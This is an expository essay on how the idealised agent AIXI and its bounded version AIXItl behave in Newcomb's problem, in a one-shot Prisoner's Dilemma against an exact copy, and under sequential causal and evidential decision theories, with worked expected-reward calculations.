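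Even the strict charge is hard to apply to AIXI, because none of its actions consists of adopting another policy. The test therefore has to be changed slightly, so that AIXI chooses a program to play in its place and values each candidate by expected reward. CDT agents fail this version too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent pays a blackmailer who has already acted, but would build agents that refuse to pay. Whether AIXI fails depends on how it models the predictor.

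### Is it a defect?

Defenders of CDT accept the calculations but deny that they count against the rule. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers the taunt in the title by saying that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Box B was already empty when they chose, and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will be rich. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1999 that a two-boxer can envy one-boxers their disposition and still be right to take both boxes.

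Parfit called the general pattern "rational irrationality". In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to hurt a man's family unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. By the same reasoning, it can be rational for a CDT agent to turn itself into a one-boxer on Monday, even if leaving $1,000 behind on Tuesday is irrational.

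Yudkowsky and Soares answer that calling one-boxing irrational here assumes what is in dispute. They also deny that the game is rigged against CDT. They agree that it would be unfair for a predictor to pay only agents that choose alphabetically, because that would reward a method of deciding. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

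The charge of reflective inconsistency needs a restriction of this kind. If somebody offered a million dollars to every agent that did not use a certain reward-maximizing rule, that rule would recommend its own replacement, but this would not be evidence of how good its choices were.

Joyce's side also relies on an analogy: refusing to smoke can't remove the lesion, and in the same way one-boxing can't fill the box. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky replies by offering a CDT agent binding commitments in both problems. The agent accepts a commitment to one-box if it takes effect before the prediction. It rejects a commitment not to smoke, even one that takes effect before the cancer spreads, because it would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering its risk of cancer. So CDT itself treats the two problems differently. I think this is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't answer Lewis's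 main point, because an agent already facing the boxes is too late to commit to anything.

Lewis tries to show that any theory of rationality could suffer in this way by imagining a predictor who instead rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard, but the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor has convincingly announced a reward for a choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT counts it as rational. When choosing, an EDT agent therefore can't expect the riches to be reserved for the choice EDT rejects, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem expects them to be reserved for the choice CDT rejects. Lewis regretfully concludes that the dispute is a standoff, in which one-boxers may consistently go on treating their wealth as evidence and two-boxers may consistently go on dismissing it.

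Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses another argument against CDT, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. One argument for two-boxing is that nobody should take an option while knowing that an identifiable alternative would have turned out better. Ahmed extends this principle to sequences of choices and describes a game, Newcomb Insurance, in which the agent first chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. CDT violates the extended principle in this game, which Ahmed thinks leaves the original principle "completely unmotivated". A defender of CDT can reply that the agent never chooses the whole sequence at once.

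Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* cites a 2009 survey in which 31% favoured two-boxing and 21% one-boxing. The other 47% gave some other answer, and about half of them said they didn't know the problem well enough.

Lewis's defence is strongest for someone already standing in front of the boxes. A person designing an agent chooses earlier, and if the prediction hasn't been made yet, CDT advises that person to build a one-boxer. The defence is also awkward for anyone who recommends AIXI because of Hutter's optimality theorem, which ranks whole agents by the reward they collect. Someone who accepts that measure can't easily dismiss a richer rival as irrational. The better reply is that the theorem covers only environments that respond to the agent's actions, and a predictor who reads the agent's program may not be among them.

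## Why might AIXItl lose a game against its own copy?

In February 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that AIXItl would fail at a simple task that a human could manage within the same limits on program length and computing time. The task was a game against an exact copy of oneself. The argument is only partly right, because an agent that cannot model its copy can still learn that the two always make the same move.

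### The 2003 challenge

The claim came up in a dispute about AI safety. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, thought that developers would learn how to give an AI good morals by experimenting with it, and was not convinced that they needed a systematic theory first. Yudkowsky expected that approach to fail, with no visible sign of trouble until the system was too capable to correct. Such an argument is hard to settle when the system is unfinished, because its designer can always promise a feature that will deal with the problem. AIXI is completely defined, so Yudkowsky offered it as a test, arguing that anyone who couldn't see what was wrong with it wasn't ready to build a real AI.

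Yudkowsky said that some physically realisable problems are easy for humans to solve for full reward but impossible for AIXI to solve even in principle. Goertzel replied, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* preserves the loose summary of Hutter's theorem that Goertzel had given the list a few months earlier.

Yudkowsky promised "an intuitively fair, physically realizable challenge with important real-world analogues". Reward alone would decide the score, so AIXItl's lack of morals could not explain a loss. The winning strategy also had to come from reasoning that AIXItl could not carry out. The SHA-512 game in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* does not meet this condition, because a player needs no insight to press the right button. AIXItl's rival would be an uploaded human (a simulation of a person) that fits within the limits t and l.

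Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the task would involve Gödel sentences. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. In Legg's version, AIXI would judge a series of mathematical statements, including Gödel sentences, and earn a reward for each correct answer. Legg suspected that this was "too Penrose like", referring to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can.

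Yudkowsky explained why a different challenge, asking AIXItl to judge Gödel sentences, would not have worked. By Gödel's theorem, a formal system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. The system can prove that conditional, but it can't prove its own consistency. Humans can't be certain that the system is consistent either, and believe it because nobody has yet found a contradiction. That is inductive reasoning, which AIXItl also uses. It might start by answering as the formal system would, lose the reward on its first Gödel sentence, and move to a more complicated rule that accepts such sentences. With enough examples, it would find the examiner's own rule, or at least do as well as any human within the same bounds.

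Yudkowsky expected the humans to lose. Someone who had been rewarded repeatedly for answering "true" to Gödel sentences would probably also answer "true" to a well-disguised sentence that amounted to "you will never call this sentence true", which would make it false.

### The game and the argument

The simplest form of Yudkowsky's actual challenge was a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With a common set of payoffs, the rewards to one player are as follows:

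| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, and if the copy defects, defecting earns 1 more. A player who takes the copy's move as fixed will therefore defect. But the copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

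Written out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Two exact copies that have received the same percepts make the same move, so each earns either 3 or 1.
2. A human who knows this can conclude that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, and can cooperate for that reason.
3. AIXItl cannot model the copy. A second AIXItl needs about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as any candidate policy has.
4. Without a model of the copy, AIXItl must treat the copy's move as unrelated to its own.
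5. If the two moves are unrelated, defecting always pays more.
6. So AIXItl defects, its copy defects too, and each earns 1, whereas the human and the human's copy earn 3 each.

The same argument applies to AIXI, which cannot model its copy either. Yudkowsky's summary was that neither agent could recognise itself in a mirror.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist on the list, disputed the claim about the human, arguing that neither a human nor AIXI can know what another mind intends and that both can only estimate it from what they observe. This is true, but a human with good evidence of having been copied doesn't need certainty. If the other player matches the human's move with probability r, cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better whenever r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

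Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also worked on decision theory, asked whether game theorists accepted this sort of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter had called "superrationality" in the 1980s. Wei Dai believed they did not. Yudkowsky replied with his own "Golden Law", which says that an agent should choose as though it were deciding for every sufficiently similar decision process. Under this principle, players should cooperate only when the known correlation between them is high enough, and neither has to care about the other. Wei Dai found this claim acceptable. It is narrower and much easier to defend than what Hofstadter had seemed to recommend, which was cooperating in every one-round game between rational players.

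Goertzel's main reply was that Hutter's theorem does not cover this game. The uploaded human is short and fast enough to be one of AIXItl's candidates, and AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any candidate that provably never overrates itself. But the theorem compares ratings after the same history and under the same sum of environment programs. In the challenge, the human plays against a second human and AIXItl plays against a second AIXItl, so replacing the player also replaces the opponent. Such a game is a policy-dependent environment, which responds to the agent's policy or code as well as to its past actions.

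A game like this may not measure intelligence. A program that always cooperates scores 3 against its copy without any reasoning. In a game that gives points only when the two players make different moves, every deterministic agent, however clever, scores nothing against an exact copy with the same percepts, while a program that flips coins wins half the time. So a low score against one's own copy isn't enough to show that an agent is stupid. Yudkowsky's case also requires that the human wins by understanding the situation and that situations like it matter. He suspected that they would matter a lot, because cooperation between similar minds might be much more common among advanced minds than among people.

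### The program that returns the agent's own move

The argument is weak where it infers that AIXItl, because it cannot model the copy, must treat the copy's move as unrelated to its own. In AIXI's equation, each percept may depend on the action the agent has just taken. One possible environment program therefore reads the agent's move, reports the same move as the other player's, and gives the corresponding reward. This program takes only a few instructions and does not simulate either player, so an AIXItl candidate can run it almost instantly and count it towards its rating.

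This program is wrong about causation, because the other machine doesn't wait for the agent's move and then imitate it. But AIXI discards a program only when it predicts a percept incorrectly, and this program predicts every percept correctly as long as the two copies keep making the same moves.

Let m be the weight, after normalization, that AIXI gives to the hypothesis that the other player does whatever it does. Suppose that the rest of the weight goes to an independent opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In a single round, the expected rewards are

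$$\text{cooperate: } 3m+(1-m)\,\frac{3+0}{2}=1.5+1.5m$$

$$\text{defect: } 1\cdot m+(1-m)\,\frac{5+1}{2}=3-2m$$

Cooperating is better when 3.5m > 1.5, which means m > 3/7, or about 43%.

The result does not depend much on the independent opponent. If that opponent cooperates with probability c, the threshold becomes

$$m>\frac{1+c}{3+c}$$

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the agent's probability that the other player matches its action is above a threshold. The threshold is 1/3 if the alternative is an opponent who always defects and 1/2 if it is one who always cooperates. The hypothesis that the other player does the opposite of what the agent does matters more, because then defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. If the program for this hypothesis is three bits longer than the matching program, it has an eighth of the matching program's weight. Including it raises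 the threshold from 43% to 49% when the alternative is an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent does.

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in the 2003 message that set out the challenge. He conceded that, in simple problems, AIXItl could stumble on incorrect hypotheses that led it to cooperate, and that later evidence would not dislodge them. He expected AIXItl to settle into bad habits in more complicated cooperative games, but had not proved that it would.

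### Learning from repeated rounds

Whether m exceeds 3/7 in the first round depends on the universal machine, and there is no particular reason to expect that it does. Take four of the simplest hypotheses about the other player and give each a quarter of the weight:

| The other player | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does what the agent does | 3 | 1 |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 5 |
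| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3 |

An agent with these beliefs defects in the first round. So does its copy, and each earns 1. Both then see that the other player defected, which rules out the player who does the opposite and the player who always cooperates. The two remaining hypotheses have half the weight each. In the second round, cooperating has an expected reward of 1.5 and defecting has 1, so both copies cooperate. That rules out the player who always defects, and the copies cooperate from then on. Because neither agent can model its copy, each earns 2 less in total than if both had cooperated from the start.

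An agent that is confident the other player will match its move cooperates even in the last round of a repeated game, when nobody can retaliate. Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, doesn't explain this, because a player who cooperates only for that reason should defect in the last round.

Learning takes longer if AIXI starts with less weight on the matching hypothesis. Suppose that weight is one in a thousand, and the rest is on an opponent who chooses at random. In each round, the matching hypothesis predicts the other player's move with certainty and the random one gives it a probability of one half, so the odds in favour of matching double. After nine rounds m is about 34%, which is not enough, and after ten it is about 51%.

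An opponent who always defects is harder to rule out. If both copies have defected from the beginning, "the other player matches me" and "the other player always defects" have predicted every round equally well, and a thousand more rounds of defection would not separate them. The agent has to try cooperating, and AIXI will do so if the possible gain is large enough. Let w be the weight on matching, with the rest on constant defection, and let N be the number of rounds left. Defecting throughout earns N. Cooperating once, and continuing only if the other player did the same, earns 3N if the matching hypothesis is true and N − 1 if it is false. The experiment is worthwhile when

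$$3Nw+(N-1)(1-w)>N,\quad\text{that is, when } w>\frac{1}{2N+1}$$

With one round left, w must exceed 1/3, but with 100 rounds left, half a percent is enough. The copy has the same history and makes the same calculation, so it tries cooperation in the same round and the experiment succeeds.

A dogmatic prior that made cooperating even once seem to end all reward would stop AIXItl from trying it, but priors of that kind also make AIXI play badly in games without copies. With less peculiar priors, AIXItl can cooperate with its copy in long, repetitive games where both receive the same percepts.

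### First encounters and different percepts

A single round leaves no time for any of this. The human can cooperate on the first attempt, once somebody has explained the game and provided evidence of the copying. AIXItl has only the weight that its earlier experience gives to the matching hypothesis. If that weight is below the threshold, AIXItl defects and earns 1.

The charge of reflective inconsistency also has some force here. Suppose that before the game AIXI can choose a program to play in its place, and that the organisers will copy whatever it chooses. The choice is then an ordinary action that affects the opponent, so an AIXI that understands these rules picks a program that cooperates and expects a reward of 3. If AIXI plays the game itself with m below 3/7, it defects. By its own standard of expected reward, it would therefore prefer to have a different program play. If m is above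 3/7, AIXI cooperates anyway and has no such reason to want a substitute.

The agents might learn about each other before they play. In later discussions on LessWrong, an online forum, one proposal was to put several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that showed each machine the others' percepts and rewards. Each could then learn that the other machines act as it does when given the same input. Critics replied that AIXItl could never recognise the others as agents like itself, because its hypotheses can't contain a whole AIXItl. But a rough regularity is enough if it predicts the right move. People learn from an early age to generalise from themselves to others without a complete model of another human brain.

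A detailed model of the world can make matters worse. In the bare game, the matching program is about as short as a program can be. In a realistic environment, a program also has to describe the room, the cables and both computers. One such program might simulate the physics of all this and feed the agent's actions into one of the two machines. It would compute the other machine's move from that machine's own code, so the move would be the same whichever action the agent fed in, and defecting would look better. To make the moves match, a program would have to find the second machine's output and overwrite it with the agent's action, and these extra instructions would lower its weight.

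AIXItl's limits happen to help it here, because no candidate can simulate a second AIXItl in the time allowed. The candidates have to use cruder programs instead, and one of these is the matching program.

Rare situations pose a milder form of the problem in the first encounter. If an agent meets its copy once in ten thousand cycles, the ten rounds of the earlier example take a hundred thousand cycles. The game may also have different moves and stakes each time. AIXI can still learn a general rule, such as "that machine always sends the signal I send", but there may be programs in which the rule has an exception for each new game. A single loss might also be too large to recover from.

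The matching program also relies on the two copies receiving the same percepts. If their cameras show them slightly different scenes, they will eventually make different moves, and the first mismatch eliminates the exact matching program. A program in which the moves match 90% of the time can replace it, but its probability rises more slowly. Starting again from one in a thousand, it would need about 19 rounds on average, compared with ten for the exact program.

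Noise of that kind only slows learning down. Games in which the copies have different roles are a greater difficulty. Suppose that two copies play a game once, and a coin toss gives one of them a dollar. That copy can keep the dollar or hand it over, in which case the other copy receives $3. Before the toss, a policy of handing over the dollar is worth $1.50 on average to each copy, and a policy of keeping it is worth $0.50. But an AIXI that finds itself with the dollar gets $1 for keeping it and nothing for handing it over. Giving more weight to hypotheses in which the copies' moves match doesn't change that, because the other copy has no move left to make.

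An environment program receives the agent's actual actions, but not what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which determines how much each copy can expect before the toss. A person could see this in advance and resolve, before the copying, to hand over the dollar. That person might still break the resolution after winning the toss, as a causal or evidential decision theorist would. Over many rounds, AIXI might learn that its gifts bring gifts in return. But the copies have different histories from the first toss onwards, so when one tries being generous, the other may not.

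## Does AIXI take one box or two in Newcomb's problem?

AIXI takes only the opaque box if more than 0.1% of its weight is on programs in which that box's contents depend on AIXI's choice. Otherwise it takes both boxes. People who know the equation well still disagree about which it would do, because the weight depends on the universal machine and on what AIXI observed before the game.

The argument for two boxes is that AIXI calculates much as a causal decision theory (CDT) agent does. Its hypotheses are programs that take its action as an input, and the action doesn't change their weights, so picking one box can't raise the probability AIXI assigns to the million being there. In any program where the contents are already settled, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.

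However, a program can also decide the contents after AIXI chooses. In Hutter's equation, a percept may depend on the latest action, which is how a program could return AIXI's own move in the game against its copy. AIXI can't see inside the opaque box until it has chosen, so a program can read the choice, fill the box if AIXI took only that one, and then print the percept.

### The threshold

Call a program "choice-reading" if the contents follow AIXI's choice, and "fixed" if they don't. The rewards are:

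| Program | Take one box | Take both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Fixed, box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Choice-reading | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Let w be the weight of the choice-reading programs after normalization, and let p be the share of the remaining weight on programs in which the box is full. If this is the last cycle, the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,w+1{,}000{,}000\,p\,(1-w)$$

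$$\text{both: } 1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,p\,(1-w)$$

The terms with p are the same in both lines, so the comparison doesn't depend on how likely AIXI thinks it is that the box is already full. One-boxing is better when 1,000,000w > 1,000, which means w > 0.001.

The threshold is the small prize divided by the large one, so it is far lower than the 43% AIXI needed to cooperate with its copy. If there were only one fixed program and one choice-reading program, the choice-reading one could be almost ten bits longer and still determine AIXI's choice.

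Small changes to the problem barely move the threshold. For example, if the contents match the choice only 99% of the time, w must exceed 0.00102 instead of 0.001. Contrary programs, which fill the box exactly when AIXI takes both, have a larger effect. If their weight is v, AIXI takes one box only when w − v > 0.001, so the choice-reading programs must be at least slightly simpler than the contrary ones.

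In the usual story, a CDT agent is certain that its choice can't affect what is in the box, which amounts to setting w to 0. If it thought there was a one-in-500 chance that its choice affected the contents, it would take one box too. AIXI can never be certain that its choice has no effect, because a program keeps some weight until a percept contradicts it. So AIXI can be seen as a CDT agent that is permanently unsure what causes what. If it takes one box, it does so because of a hypothesis that is false on the ordinary reading of the problem, where the predictor filled the box beforehand and nothing has touched it since. Critics of AIXI don't regard this as solving the problem.

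When w is below the threshold, the charge of reflective inconsistency applies, as it did in the game against the copy. An AIXI that understands the rules would take both boxes if it played the game itself, but if it could choose a substitute before the predictor makes her forecast, it would choose one that takes only one box.

### What sets the weight

For an AIXI that has experienced almost nothing, w is probably large enough. "Pay a million for this button and a thousand for that one" is a very short program, so an ordinary universal machine would give it a good share of the weight. The dispute is about an AIXI that knows a lot about the world, as the human player in Newcomb's problem does.

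In a forum debate, one participant proposed a way to teach AIXI the rules. AIXI watches the predictor play against a thousand other agents while its own boxes stand untouched in view. It sees her put the money in (or not) before each player arrives, and it sees that she is nearly always right. The simplest explanation is that the predictor examines each player and works out the choice from what she finds. A choice-reading program would need an exception in which the predictor treats AIXI differently and consults the action input. If the exception takes 30 bits, the program has about a billionth of the weight of the same program without it, so AIXI takes both boxes. On this view, learning more physics makes AIXI act more like a CDT agent and win less money.

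The participant who expected one-boxing replied that every useful program already contains something similar. To model AIXI's robot arm, a program has to feed the action input into the motors, although nothing in the surrounding physics explains where that input comes from. Feeding the same input to the predictor takes one more connection. This participant estimated that the connection would add less than a hundred bits to the program's length, and pointed out that a camera supplies that much information in a fraction of a second.

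The argument from the camera is weak, because data that two programs predict equally well can't change the ratio of their weights. AIXI would need data that distinguish the programs, such as a series of games in which it sometimes took one box and sometimes both, and the contents matched its choice every time. If its choices followed no simple pattern, a fixed program would have to store one extra bit per game to get the contents right, while a choice-reading program would need none. If the choice-reading program started with a handicap of 100 bits, 90 games would reduce it to 10, and w would be close to the threshold.

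But AIXI's choices would have to vary for some other reason. (The suggestion in the debate was that AIXI might sometimes not want the money, for fear of burglars.) If it always takes both boxes, an always-empty box explains the results equally well, like the opponent who always defects in the earlier game. With N games left, and all the weight on either choice-reading or always-empty programs, taking one box as an experiment is worthwhile when

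$$w>\frac{1}{999N+1}$$

With 100 games left, a weight of about one in 100,000 is enough to justify the experiment, so an AIXI with a handicap of 15 bits would run it. With a handicap of 100 bits, no realistic number of games would justify it, so AIXI would keep collecting $1,000 a game and never learn that it could get $1 million.

Another argument for one-boxing was that choice-reading programs aren't really wrong about physics. In a deterministic universe, an agent that takes one box must have had a different past, all the way back to the beginning, from one that takes both, and the predictor reads the signs of that past. A program that has the action available from the start is a crude model of this. The objection was that AIXI's percepts are not allowed to depend on its later actions, so the program must make the action available to the predictor while keeping it out of AIXI's earlier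 percepts. The defender answered that an opaque box does this. The box does hide its own contents, but a different past would normally leave traces elsewhere, and the program would have to hide those too.

Another suggestion relied on a program that guesses AIXI's choice, fills the box accordingly, and runs forever without printing anything if the guess is wrong. Under Hutter's formula, a program contributes no reward to an action after which it prints nothing. Such a program that guesses one-boxing would therefore add to the value of taking one box and add nothing to the value of taking both. But a program that fills the box and runs forever if AIXI takes only one is about as short, and it adds only to the value of taking both. No percept can favour either program over the same program without the check on AIXI's choice.

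Some participants thought AIXI had to take one box by definition. They argued that if the evidence has convinced AIXI that it faces Newcomb's problem, it must put most of its weight on outcomes in which the contents match the choice. Their calculation divides the probability of each outcome by the probability of the action. This suits an agent that also predicts its own actions, but AIXI assigns no probabilities to its actions. It can be convinced that the predictor is excellent, conclude that she has left the opaque box empty, and take both boxes, and the contents will still match its choice.

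### Predicting an agent that no program can compute

Since AIXI is incomputable, none of its hypotheses can contain a predictor who works out AIXI's choice by running AIXI's equation. This seems to help the choice-reading programs, because they can copy the choice from their input even though no program can calculate what AIXI will do in every case.

The reply in the debate was that a predictor doesn't have to run AIXI's equation. She can reason that AIXI will believe the contents of the boxes are fixed and will therefore take both. This reasoning is short and computable, so AIXI can follow it too. It expects the opaque box to be empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000, as she predicted.

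The predictor's shortcut assumes that w is below 0.001, which is what the two sides were arguing about. If AIXI's earlier experience has put w above 0.001, similar reasoning leads her to predict one-boxing and fill the box. She can't calculate w exactly, but a rough estimate is enough unless w is very close to 0.001. AIXI's incomputability therefore doesn't rule out a good predictor, and it doesn't determine whether AIXI would take one box or two.

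### Sequential versions of CDT and EDT

Newcomb's problem has one decision, while AIXI makes many in sequence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extend CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent has a model μ of an environment that contains the agent itself. The environment has a hidden state s, such as the contents of the box, which may influence both the percepts and the agent's actions. Unlike AIXI's programs, μ therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's actions.

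Write h for the history, a for the next action, e for the next percept and π for the agent's policy from now on. There are three ways to predict e:

$$\text{SCDT:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$$

$$\text{SAEDT:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$$

$$\text{SPEDT:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,\pi)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,\pi)$$

Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) infers the hidden state from the past alone. Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) also treats the next action as evidence about that state, and sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) treats everything the agent would do in the rest of its life as evidence. At each step of a fixed lifetime, each rule adds the reward from the percept e to the value of continuing. Causal decision theory has only one sequential version because it treats actions as interventions, and planned interventions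 are not evidence about the hidden state.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter programmed all three rules and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | SCDT | SAEDT | SPEDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| With a contract | Signs, takes one | Doesn't sign, takes one | Doesn't sign, takes one |
| With a chance to look | Doesn't care, takes both | Doesn't look, takes one | Doesn't look, takes one |
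| Kitten | Pets it | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, pets it | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet it | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet it |

The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. An SCDT agent signs if it can before the prediction is made, and ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without signing. In another version, the agent may open the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents refuse to look because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

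The kitten problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, but the lesion is replaced by a parasite that makes people fond of cats. In the last problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to remove the parasite. The SPEDT agent takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't pay. The SAEDT agent does not treat a choice it hasn't yet faced as evidence, so it pays. Each of the three rules does badly on some problem, and the paper concludes that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer.

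The paper doesn't discuss which decision theory AIXI fits, but its formulas make this fairly clear. If we treat the environment program as the hidden state, AIXI's calculation has the form of SCDT. It weights programs based on the history, doesn't change those weights when it considers an action, and computes what each program would print. SAEDT would give the same answer, though, because AIXI's programs assign no probabilities to actions, so an action can't be evidence about which program is running. The paper proves a special case of this, that SCDT and SAEDT agree when there is only one hidden state.

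That result also explains why the forum debate was so hard to settle. A modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the chance events that follow the action. In Newcomb's problem, a single state replaces the states "full" and "empty", and in it taking one box yields the million with probability 0.99 and taking both yields it with probability 0.01. The evidential rules make the same choices as before, but SCDT now takes one box. The revised model is a noisy choice-reading program, and the original one corresponds to the fixed programs. Everitt, Leike and Hutter say that there is no general principle for choosing between the two models. AIXI uses both, with weights that depend on program length and past percepts.

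AIXI would also sometimes refuse to look in the box before choosing. A program that sets the contents by reading AIXI's choice can't show them before AIXI chooses. If AIXI looks first, the contents no longer depend on its choice, so it takes both boxes whatever it sees. An AIXI that would take one box without looking may therefore do better by leaving the box closed.

### When the predictor reads the policy

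A choice-reading program models the predictor as if she had seen the action. She may instead have read the policy, and if the policy involves chance, she knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learning agents in this situation in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They note that if the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An ordinary learner would then find that taking one box pays more.

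Their own model is the Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and transitions between states may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know it is timid. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, whichever action the agent then takes. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

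The agents in the study are value-based, meaning they keep a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the final policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns a reward of 5 when 10 was possible.

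An agent might take one box 99% of the time and both boxes 1% of the time to explore. The predictor reads these probabilities and nearly always fills the opaque box, so when the agent takes both, it usually gets 15 instead of 10. The agent learns that taking both is better and does so more often, and the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty more often. An agent that stops exploring might keep taking one box, because it would no longer gather evidence against doing so.

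Bell and colleagues also show that every process of this kind has a ratifiable policy if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but that an agent may never settle on one. In Death in Damascus, a story by Gibbard and Harper, the agent must be in one of two cities tomorrow, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find it. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city with probability one half. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't converge to this policy.

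In a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad than meeting him in Damascus, the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. Agents that choose more randomly, and only gradually favour the better action, reliably found this policy as long as their randomness decreased slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the agent's own probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win, neither these agents nor those that mostly take the best-looking action seemed to settle down in the simulations. The latter kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither kind can converge in this game.

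AIXI avoids the trap in Newcomb's problem because it doesn't explore at random. It calculates a single action from the history, so a predictor who reads its policy knows exactly what it will do, even when it is experimenting. AIXI would never find the box full after deciding to take both, and its percepts would always fit the choice-reading program. This predictability is a handicap in Death in Damascus. A predictor who can work out AIXI's action meets it in the city it chooses every time, while an agent that tosses a coin survives half the time.

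Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves that an agent with beliefs about its own decisions can face a problem in which it expects to choose badly. A predictor who knows the agent's beliefs puts the only prize in one of n boxes, choosing a box that the agent thinks it will pick with probability 1/n or less. With ten boxes, the agent must expect to miss the prize at least 90% of the time. Hoang points out that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because in AIXI's framework the reward for an action can't depend on how likely AIXI thought the action was. This assumption makes AIXI's problem easier, and Hoang mentions the criticism that it is unrealistic for an agent that others can analyse.

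### Judging learners by regret

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, which is the gap between what it earned and what a better choice would have earned under the same conditions. They commonly require the average regret per round to shrink to zero. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), object that in a version of Newcomb's problem this requirement favours the policy that earns the least. With the usual prizes, a one-boxer who finds the million every round could each time have taken another $1,000 from the same boxes, so its average regret stays at $1,000. A two-boxer who always finds the opaque box empty has no regret. If both actions pay the same amount, and that amount depends on how the agent chooses, every learner meets the requirement, including those that choose badly.

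One way around these difficulties is to assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies of learners that do this and end up with whichever policy has the highest expected reward by EDT's standard. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a recent example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Such an agent can keep a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy with the best worst case.

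In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and up to $10, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. Taking one box is the better policy if she is right more than 55% of the time, and in simulations the agent consistently switched to one box at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and her accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for its worst-case reasoning to handle. It succeeded because it compared policies using a formula that already included the predictor's response to each one. AIXI would have to infer that response from its percepts, using programs that receive its actions but not its policy.

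## Can AIXI plan around changes to its own code and body?

AIXI can learn to avoid many kinds of damage, but in its equation, nothing can change how it chooses its later actions. Each future action in the equation is the one that will look best at that time, so AIXI plans as if it will always be there to choose. But a real machine might rewrite its own program, an engineer might rewrite it, or a heavy object might crush its processor.

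### Three ways to judge a rewrite

The easiest case for AIXI is a rewrite that affects the world only through the actions the new program takes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) studies agents that can make any such rewrite at any time. The paper deliberately exaggerates this ability so that proofs that agents won't misuse it also cover agents with fewer opportunities to rewrite themselves.

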